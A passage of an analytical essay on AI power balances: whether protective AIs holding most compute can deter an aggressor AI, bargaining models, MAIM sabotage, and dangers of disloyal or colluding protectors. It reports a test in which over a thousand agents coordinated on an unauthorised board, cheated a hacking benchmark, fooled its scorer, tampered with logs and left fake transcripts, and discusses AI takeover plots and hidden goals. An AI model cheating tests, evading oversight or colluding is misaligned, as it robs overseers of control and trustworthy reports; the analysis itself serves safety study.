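| 90 to 10 | 9 times | 81 times |
| 99 to 1 | 99 times | 9,801 times |

If protective AIs fought by the square law, a 9 to 1 lead in compute would be very reassuring, but only if they concentrated their forces. Suppose they have 70 units spread evenly over seven sites, and an equally effective aggressor attacks each site in turn with all of its 30. The aggressor's squared strength starts at 900 and falls by 100 at each site, so it destroys all seven sites and still has about 14 units left. Dispersal makes it more likely that something survives a first strike, but it can also let a smaller enemy win.

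AI systems may not fight in either way. Chips don't fire at each other as soldiers do, and an AI can restore lost copies from a backup. The protectors could also use chips at many sites on one problem without moving them, so being spread out might weaken them less than it would weaken an army. But a flaw shared by every site would cancel their advantage in numbers.

### Searching for flaws

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, draws on a more plausible picture from research into cyber conflict. An attacker and a defender both search the defender's software for flaws, and the attacker wins if it finds one the defender has missed. If each side can find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will succeed. If both search very thoroughly, the defender finds and repairs nearly every flaw. The researchers Garfinkel and Dafoe call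 this shift in the defender's favour "offence-defence scaling".

A simple calculation shows the effect of a lead in compute. Suppose the software has 100 flaws, and a side that puts x units of effort into finding them misses each one with probability e^(−x). The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attack.

| Attacker's effort | Chance of success if the defender makes the same effort | Chance if the defender makes nine times the effort |
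|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 49% | nearly 0 |
| 10 | 0.5% | nearly 0 |

The defender has the same 9 to 1 advantage in the first and third rows, but it is nearly certain to lose in the first and nearly certain to win in the third. When each side has ten units, the defender doesn't need an advantage. So in this kind of conflict, the defender's share of compute matters less than whether it has searched thoroughly enough, though a large share makes a thorough search easier.

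A better model can overcome a large advantage in compute. Suppose 99 of the flaws are ordinary, but the hundredth is so subtle that only the aggressor's model can recognise it. The protectors could search for years on nine times as many chips without finding it. With one unit of effort, the aggressor has a 63 per cent chance of finding it. No number of chips would make up for the protectors' weaker model in this case, whereas Lanchester's formulas would treat the better model as a multiplier that enough chips could outweigh.

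The essay *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues for a stricter requirement, that a defensive AI needs at least all the capabilities an offensive AI would need to threaten humanity's existence. It holds that the defender, starting with the same resources, should be able to do all the same damage. This is plausible for finding software flaws, where attackers and defenders do much the same work, but less plausible as a general rule. A water company can keep its pumps off every network without knowing how to hack them, and people can store food without knowing how to cause a famine. The thesis is probably right about threats that defenders have to recognise, but too strict about threats they can simply block.

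Some people who debate the future of AI doubt that a hostile AI would be only a nuisance to a rival with a trillion times as much compute, because the smaller AI might discover a weapon or an argument that the larger one hadn't considered. One reply is that the larger AI could use a tiny fraction of its resources to constantly watch every place where a hostile AI might arise. This would work only until someone found a way to compute that the surveillance missed. Both arguments suggest that an enormous lead in compute is more useful for preventing a hostile AI from getting started than for fighting one that already has a plan.

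### How sharply numbers count

Economists summarise all these possibilities with a contest success function, which gives each side's chance of winning according to what it puts into the conflict. In one common form, if the aggressor has compute y and the protectors have compute x, the aggressor's chance of winning is

**p = yᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)**

where m measures how decisive an advantage in compute is.

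| Aggressor's share of compute | p if m = 0.5 | p if m = 1 | p if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

Christiano's assumption corresponds to the middle column, where each side's prospects are proportional to its resources. This gives less protection than it seems against a linear AI, which keeps the peace only if p, its chance of seizing everything, is no higher than its present share. Here the two are always equal, so the AI is indifferent between peace and war, and any small advantage would make it prefer war. Taking compute away from the aggressor therefore doesn't help, because it lowers p and the value of peace by the same amount.

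For a linear AI with less than half of the compute, attacking is a bad bet if m is 2 and a good bet if m is 0.5. Protectors may therefore gain more by making a larger share of compute count for more in a conflict, for example by removing single points of failure, than by raising their share from 90 to 99 per cent. An AI with diminishing returns to resources is much less of a problem. By the square-root measure used earlier, a 1 per cent share is worth 0.10 in peace, so even the 9 per cent chance of winning in the first column isn't enough to make it attack.

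### Who has the chips?

These arguments assume a majority that acts together and is loyal to humanity, but no such group exists. The closest is five American companies that, by Epoch AI's estimate, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they cooperated perfectly, Taylor's theorem would guarantee them two-thirds of the total. Under the square law, an enemy with all the remaining compute would have to be about six times as effective to match them. But the companies are competitors, and on average each owns only about 14 per cent.

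Companies also use their chips for purposes other than defence, such as renting them to customers and training new models. Suppose the five devoted a tenth of their compute to protection, while an aggressor devoted all of a 5 per cent share to its attack. The protectors would then have 7.1 per cent against 5, an advantage of about 1.4 to 1. They could probably divert more chips in an emergency, but only if they noticed it in time.

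The aggressor might even be one of their customers. Christiano worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A majority of compute could be lost this way without any fighting, as businesses put a capable but disloyal system in charge of more and more of their hardware.

### Can a large lead last?

Even a loyal majority can lose its lead if the smaller side grows faster. If the protectors have nine times as much compute as the aggressor, the aggressor needs about 3.17 more doublings than the protectors to catch up. If the aggressor's compute doubles every four months and the protectors' every six, the aggressor gains one doubling per year and catches up in about 38 months.

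| Starting ratio | Time to catch up if the doubling times are 4 and 6 months | Time to catch up if they are 5 and 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 15 months | 37 months |
| 9 to 1 | 38 months | 95 months |
| 99 to 1 | 80 months | 199 months |

Raising the protectors' share from 90 to 99 per cent makes their lead last three and a half years longer in the first case. Lengthening the aggressor's doubling time from four months to five makes the 9 to 1 lead last almost five years longer. If both sides doubled at the same rate, the ratio would never change.

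The smaller side might grow faster because it uses no resources to support people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes this argument with a model in which AIs receive new resources in proportion to what they already have, and each decides how much to give to humans. AIs that care too little about humans give nothing once human support is above a certain level, and reinvest everything. The more generous AIs then fall behind until they can no longer keep support above that level. One sufficiently selfish AI with some resources is enough to produce this result.

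The proof allows for a slow decline. Suppose selfish AIs double their resources every year, while loyal AIs give a tenth of their growth to people, so their resources double only 0.9 times a year. Loyal AIs that began with a 99 to 1 lead would keep a majority for about 66 years. In the paper's model the decline would be even slower, because total resources grow by at most a fixed amount each period instead of doubling repeatedly.

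A majority could also prevent the minority from growing. Christiano mentions taxing those who save everything for future influence. Protectors that controlled the chip factories could refuse to supply an AI they distrusted. Neither measure would help much if the aggressor could build its own factories or do more with each chip. It might also grow faster by skipping safety tests that the protectors insist on.

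### When an early lead becomes permanent

A lead can also grow. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which progress speeds up, and another three months to reach a strong superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover point, so the gap in capability becomes enormous even though the projects are still six months apart.

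Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure a lead in time. Their basic model has two AIs, and an attack succeeds if the attacker can prepare it before the defender finishes its defences. Let AT be the time needed to prepare an attack, DT the time needed to prepare a defence, and LT the time by which the second AI lags behind the first. If the leader attacks, it wins when

**AT < DT + LT**

If the follower attacks, it wins only when AT + LT < DT. The table applies these conditions to an aggressor and a protector, with two attack times and a defence time of 30 days in both columns.

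| Aggressor's position | Attack takes 20 days | Attack takes 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days ahead | succeeds | succeeds |
| 5 days ahead | succeeds | fails |
| 5 days behind | succeeds | fails |
| 15 days behind | fails | fails |

Protectors need a lead when attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, but can be slightly behind when attacks are slower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out examples in which the attack time, the defence time and the lag are all uncertain. With averages of 6 days for the attack, 3 for the defence and 60 for the lag, the leader is almost certain to win. If the attack takes 30 days on average and the lag is 15, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 per cent.

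Compute affects the times in this model. A protector with more chips can search its software sooner, which shortens DT. But more chips may not speed up every step. Hospitals may take weeks to install an update that an AI wrote in an hour, and replacing vulnerable hardware takes longer. If such steps take 25 of the 30 days, ten times as much compute would at best cut DT to 25.5 days, and the protector would still lose to an attack that takes 20 days.

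Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving defenders a head start, for instance with automated systems that find and repair flaws. A developer could do this by letting maintainers of important software use a new model before anyone else. In the example, 15 days of early access would defeat the 20-day attack, just as a 15-day lead does. Early access would not help against an aggressor that had already stolen the model or trained an equally good one.

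The model also assumes that a completed defence stops every later attack. That is too optimistic if each new generation of AI models finds flaws that the previous one missed. The protectors would then need a new head start for each generation, because a single late defence would be enough for the aggressor to succeed.

Expected changes in the balance of power can also cause a war. In the first section's example, victory was worth 100 to the aggressor, defeat nothing, and peace 30. Suppose its chance of success is 20 per cent today but will be 40 per cent in a year. Attacking now is worth only 20, so it keeps the agreement but plans to break it later. If instead its chance is 35 per cent today and will fall to 10 per cent as the protectors pull ahead, it has a reason to attack at once. The protectors could discourage this by promising to leave it alone once they are stronger, which would raise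 the value of peace. But as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, the stronger side may still gain by attacking after the weaker side has accepted a bargain, so the aggressor would need some reason to believe the promise.

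## What dangers does superiority create, and would dividing it among several protectors remove them?

Superiority lowers p, the chance that an attack succeeds. But it can also lower Q, the value of peace to an aggressor AI, because the aggressor has less reason to value an agreement that much stronger protectors could break whenever they liked.

In the first section's example, victory was worth 100 to the aggressor, peace 30 and defeat nothing. If we ignore retaliation, an attack with a 25 per cent chance of success is worth 25, so an aggressor that trusts the protectors completely keeps the peace. The protectors then add enough compute to cut that chance to 15 per cent. If the aggressor thinks they are only 40 per cent likely to honour the agreement once they can safely break it, peace is worth 12 to it and an attack is worth 15, so the added compute provokes a war.

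| Chance that an attack succeeds | Trust in the protectors needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 25% | 83% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 3% |

The larger the protectors' lead, the less an aggressor has to trust them before it will choose peace over attack, so gaining superiority may be more dangerous than having it. But some trust is always necessary, because an aggressor that is sure to lose everything in peace will attack even with a 1 per cent chance of winning.

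### Why two sides fight when both would prefer a deal

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the aggressor wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the aggressor and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the protectors. Both sides do better from a deal that gives the aggressor a share x, as long as

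**p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)**

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, any share between 24 and 44 per cent leaves both sides better off than war. The range is always d wide, because a deal preserves the fraction d that war would destroy.

But the two sides may disagree about p. If the aggressor puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent, it will demand at least 48 per cent of the pot. Protectors who put that chance at 30 per cent will offer at most 44 per cent, so there is no deal. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AIs, because benchmark scores don't translate into chances of winning a war, the weapons would be new, and neither side would have earlier wars to learn from. People might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at nearly 100 per cent.

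Two AIs might judge each other better than people would, but they would still have reasons to bluff. Secrecy would make the problem worse, because the hidden sites that let a small force survive a first strike also make its strength hard to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a secret cyberattack may already have crippled one side without its knowledge, so that both sides expect to win. A very large and visible lead would help, because the weaker side would be unlikely to misjudge its chances.

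### A protector that is pulling ahead

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war can still fail to reach a deal if those odds are changing. Suppose there is a new pot worth 1 to divide in each of four years. A war destroys a fifth of that year's pot and every later one, and the winner keeps the rest. The aggressor has a 40 per cent chance of winning this year, so attacking now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 4, or 1.28. Its chance then falls to 10 per cent, either gradually or all at once. The table shows the smallest share of each year's pot that would keep it from attacking.

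| Year | Chance of winning, gradual fall | Share needed | Chance of winning, sudden fall | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 40% | 104% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 8% |

If the fall is sudden, the protectors would have to hand over more than the whole of the first year's pot to prevent an attack. They could promise a bigger share later, but by then the aggressor would accept 8 per cent, so it has no reason to believe them. It attacks in the first year, even though a war leaves both sides worse off than a deal they could trust.

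This fits Fearon's later argument that bargaining can cope with gradual shifts in power. Goldstein worries that AI will produce sudden ones, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow and because AIs may speed up AI research. In Goldstein's paper, AI is the rising power and humanity the declining one, but the same reasoning applies to an aggressor falling behind the protectors. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Protectors could follow that advice by building up slowly and openly, but this would also give the aggressor more time to prepare. The protectors' developers also may not know how capable the next model will be until they have trained it.

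Some concessions would change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and one that people allow to improve itself becomes stronger. Goldstein expects compromise on such questions to be especially difficult. An agreement that gives an aggressor a fixed share of energy is safer than one that gives it a fixed share of new chips.

If a war starts, the two sides may struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's game, with the payoffs multiplied by ten, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human armies have used borders, rivers and the difference between soldiers and civilians as signs of where the other side will stop. In a war between AIs, each side could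 spare the other's data centres, but only the protectors would have people to lose. One remedy Goldstein mentions is a published list that matches each human city to a cluster of the AI's computers that would be attacked in return.

The bargaining model also stops being reassuring when one side is overwhelmingly strong. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. With d close to zero, protectors would gain almost nothing from a deal, and only their restraint would protect the other side.

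### Could AIs make promises that governments can't?

People inside a state can trust contracts because courts and police enforce them. The American states created a federal government over themselves. Great powers have never had an enforcer that they all trusted with enough weapons to hold them to their agreements.

Two rival AIs might be able to jointly train a new AI, inspect its weights, and give it enough power to punish whichever of them broke their agreement. They could reach a deal even if their goals were opposed. An aggressor with a 10 per cent chance of conquering everything might accept a fair lottery with a 10 per cent chance of receiving everything, because it would avoid the destruction of a fight. Humanity would presumably want a safer arrangement, such as a fixed share for each side.

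This wouldn't work for an AI that valued its opponent's losses for their own sake, because the damage done by a war would no longer deter it. It also wouldn't work if an AI's owners had irrevocably forbidden it to bargain. Verification is a more likely obstacle. Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, either side could secretly sabotage the new AI during training, and any tool for checking it would need checking too. The two sides might tolerate some uncertainty if war looked bad enough, but a side that expected to fall hopelessly behind within months might attack before the talks finished.

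Strength would still matter even with better promises. In Fearon's model with d = 0.2, protectors with a 10 per cent chance of winning a war would get 8 to 28 per cent of the pot, while those with a 90 per cent chance would get 72 to 92 per cent. The enforcer would also have to be stronger than anyone it was supposed to restrain, so everyone would need to trust it with the superiority they didn't trust each other with.

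### What a bid for superiority looks like from outside

A protective AI might be loyal to all of humanity, but it would run on hardware in particular countries. Other governments would see one country collecting most of the world's AI chips and couldn't confirm that the AI was loyal to everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project gives a rival reason for alarm whether or not its builders keep control of the AI. If they do, they may be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and if they don't, the AI threatens everyone. They recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike can also make governments quick to attack in a crisis. They don't think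 China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into one.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state bids for dominance, its rivals would spy on the project, then secretly tamper with its training runs, then openly attack its power and cooling, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They would act before the project succeeds, so they don't need a second-strike capability. MAIM works mainly by denial, lowering the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened.

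In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks has suggested that rivals should act once a state has thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI thinks that may be too late, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win rivals the right to inspect each other's projects, but MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a rival can't know when to threaten sabotage. Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that believed its survival was at stake might accept such delays and carry on. MIRI would prefer to draw the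 line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has estimated the probability of the steps in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The estimates are rough, but they show that a stand-off can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is more likely than not.

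Delaney and Peter Wildeford objected that retaliation might be unreliable and that the victim might not know who had attacked it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, while preemptive sabotage needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit. They also think that vague lines can deter, as no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the United States must be to provoke a nuclear response. If a state races ahead anyway, the threat of sabotage still forces it to spend money on protection.

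The reply on attribution is convincing. The last point, however, is a concession that MAIM may only slow a determined state down. In the simulations described earlier, strikes delayed AI development by up to about three years, which might be long enough to negotiate but wouldn't settle who eventually leads.

Under MAIM, a government may also have to choose between reassuring its rivals and making its protective AIs safe from a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid fortifying their large data centres, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But if Chinese hackers can disable a protective AI, an aggressor AI probably can too.

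### How a stronger side could reassure a weaker one

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't destroy them even if AI made it dominant. Good behaviour now proves little, because the country would face different temptations once it was dominant. Its leaders and their aims may also change.

Making a large sacrifice up front doesn't prove that a government won't abuse its dominance. Suppose an honest government would sacrifice up to 30 to avoid a preventive attack. A government that planned to abuse its dominance, and expected to gain 100 by doing so, would sacrifice up to 130, so it could match any sacrifice the honest government was willing to make. A convincing promise needs a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word, and in this example the penalty must be at least 100. Damage to its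 reputation probably isn't enough, since a dominant state might no longer need anyone's good opinion.

Patell and Guest suggest some arrangements with larger penalties, which they call speculative:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.
- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working when they cross a border. Checking a border is simpler, because the weapon needs to know only where it is.
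- It could connect important assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, to a system that shuts them down if it detects an American first strike.

Each of these measures has weaknesses. A dominant state might take its chips back by force, although it would have to attack both the host and its intended victim at once. It might also train a new AI outside the arrangement, or fool the sensors. AI could make the state so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would hardly matter.

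Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure what will happen. A government might see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy other states. The overall chance of that destruction is 10 per cent. If a package of imperfect measures cuts the 40 per cent chance to 20, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent, which may be low enough to prevent a war.

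Protective AIs could use similar methods with an aggressor. In the example at the start of this section, the aggressor had a 15 per cent chance of winning and 40 per cent trust in the agreement, so it attacked. Suppose the protectors let it hold a switch that can shut down some of their data centres. If this raises its trust to 60 per cent, peace is worth 18, and the aggressor keeps the agreement as long as its chance of winning stays below 18 per cent. The switch helps if it adds less than three percentage points to that chance. It gives the weaker side a small deterrent of its own, but the protectors must make sure the aggressor can't also use it to begin a successful attack.

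### When the protector is the danger

A protective AI is loyal by definition, but people have to decide which AIs to trust before they can be certain which are loyal, and they may choose wrongly. If they give most of the world's compute to an AI that has been hiding its real goals, nobody will be able to stop it.

A smaller protective force does less damage if people have wrongly trusted it. Suppose that with a small force, an outside aggressor has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and the force itself has a 20 per cent chance if it is disloyal. With a superior force, the aggressor's chance falls to 1 per cent, but a disloyal force is certain to take over. The table adds the two dangers together and ignores any overlap.

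| Chance that the protector is disloyal | Total danger, small force | Total danger, superior force |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 11% | 12.2% | 12% |
| 20% | 14% | 21% |

On these numbers, superiority is the better choice if people are at least 89 per cent sure that the protector is loyal. The choice therefore depends on how well they can test its loyalty. If the outside danger with a small force were only 3 per cent, they would have to be more than 97 per cent sure.

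The size of a force is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. A small disloyal AI that can cut the power to particular data centres might cause a disaster in a few cities, while one that controls nuclear or biological weapons could kill billions. The argument for a limited force therefore works only if the force's means of retaliation are limited too.

A protector can also serve the wrong people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it for surveillance so thorough that no one could ever overthrow the government. The usual checks on leaders may not cover how they use AI. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI could fall outside this definition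 because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Developers could try to train the protector to refuse unlawful or aggressive orders, whoever gives them. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how an AI should behave. They also consider having each AI build only successors that keep the same rule, but warn that this would be extremely difficult and carry major risks. It could lock in badly chosen principles, and an AI that resists changes to its goals is harder to correct if it turns out to be disloyal.

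### Several protectors instead of one

Dividing the compute among several protectors seems to keep the benefits of superiority without requiring trust in any one protector. Suppose five protectors each hold 18 per cent of the world's compute and an aggressor holds the remaining 10. If one protector joins the aggressor, the other four still have 72 per cent. If two join, the other three have 54. The aggressor's side gets a majority only if a third joins.

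If each of five protectors has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is. But the chance that three or more are is only about 0.9 per cent, compared with a 10 per cent chance of disaster if a single protector holds all the capability. The advantage of dividing capability shrinks quickly if the protectors share a cause of disloyalty, such as a flaw in how they were all trained.

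| Chance of a shared cause that makes all five disloyal | Chance that at least three are disloyal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10% |

(Each protector has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal in every row.)

Real AI systems have much in common because their developers use similar training methods and much of the same text, and hire from one another. A government in a hurry might also put the same model in charge of its army, police and power grid, because running several would be slower and more expensive. Some people hope that local police forces and small states will keep their own security systems. This might prevent an aggressor from disarming everyone at once, but an aggressor that commanded the factories and robots of the largest economies might still win the war that followed.

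Disloyal AIs with different goals could also agree to overthrow humanity and share the proceeds, but the risk of betrayal would make joining such a plot less attractive. Suppose all five protectors are disloyal and each would receive a fifth of a prize worth 100. If the plot has an 80 per cent chance of working when nobody informs, joining it is worth 16 to each plotter. This falls to about 10.5 if each thinks that every other plotter has a 10 per cent chance of informing. People could then break the plot by offering informers slightly more than that. People's promises may also be more believable than the plotters', because people have courts and contracts, while the plotters know that their partners are willing to deceive people to get power.

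But people would have to make the offer, and they might not think of it or might refuse to pay. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would demand a much larger reward than one satisfied with a modest sum. People would also have to recognise a true accusation. If they believed an informer only half the time, they would have to double the reward, to about 21. Much more capable AIs could accuse one another with technical arguments that no person could judge. They might also avoid having to trust one another's promises by arranging the takeover so that each kept enough power to protect its own share. Plots are therefore easiest to break while people can still check the evidence for themselves.

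Rivalry among the protectors has some benefits even without informers. In Thompson's model of competing AIs, people can move from one AI's territory to another's, so each AI treats them better. But competing protectors may fear one another, and if one suddenly pulls ahead, the others must decide whether to attack now, like an aggressor whose chance of winning is about to fall.

### Twelve hundred separate agents

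In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how they did it. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, reports in a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), used an unauthorised shared message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

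noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the scale as more than 70,000 messages, with 700 agents taking part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake, so overseers who relied on the transcripts could have been misled about what the agents did.

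The agents were in different sandboxes, but they found a way to communicate and hundreds of them joined the same project. This is worrying for plans to divide power among several AIs. Five copies of one company's model in five data centres may provide little more safety than a single copy.

The incident is much weaker evidence about protectors from different developers, because all these agents came from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has had similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This suggests that shared training methods produce shared faults, but it doesn't show that one company's AIs would conspire with another's.

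It also doesn't show that loyal AIs would betray people. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and the agents were trying to get a better score. Nobody had asked them to protect anyone, and these accounts give no sign that they wanted to seize power. An AI that cheats on a test might still defend people in a war, although its developers would have less reason to trust it.

About 500 agents didn't join the attack, but they didn't necessarily all refuse. Some may not have known about it or may have had nothing to contribute. At least one did refuse, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about the findings, quotes it calling another agent's activity malicious. Its refusal didn't stop the others. A loyal minority among the protectors would need a reliable way to warn people, and enough power to interfere if the warning came too late.

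Developers could make protectors more independent by using different training data, hardware and staff, and by cutting the connections between them. But protectors that can't communicate can't easily combine against an aggressor, while a channel that lets them plan a defence would also let them plan a takeover. People could restrict the channel to short messages in a fixed format, such as a warning that a site is under attack, though this would make complicated joint operations harder.

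Rival governments could also each run one of the protectors. The systems would then probably share fewer flaws, and no government would have to accept another's dominance. China would still see five protectors owned by American companies as American superiority. If the rival governments quarrelled, however, the majority would split, and an aggressor would have a strong reason to encourage the quarrel before attacking.
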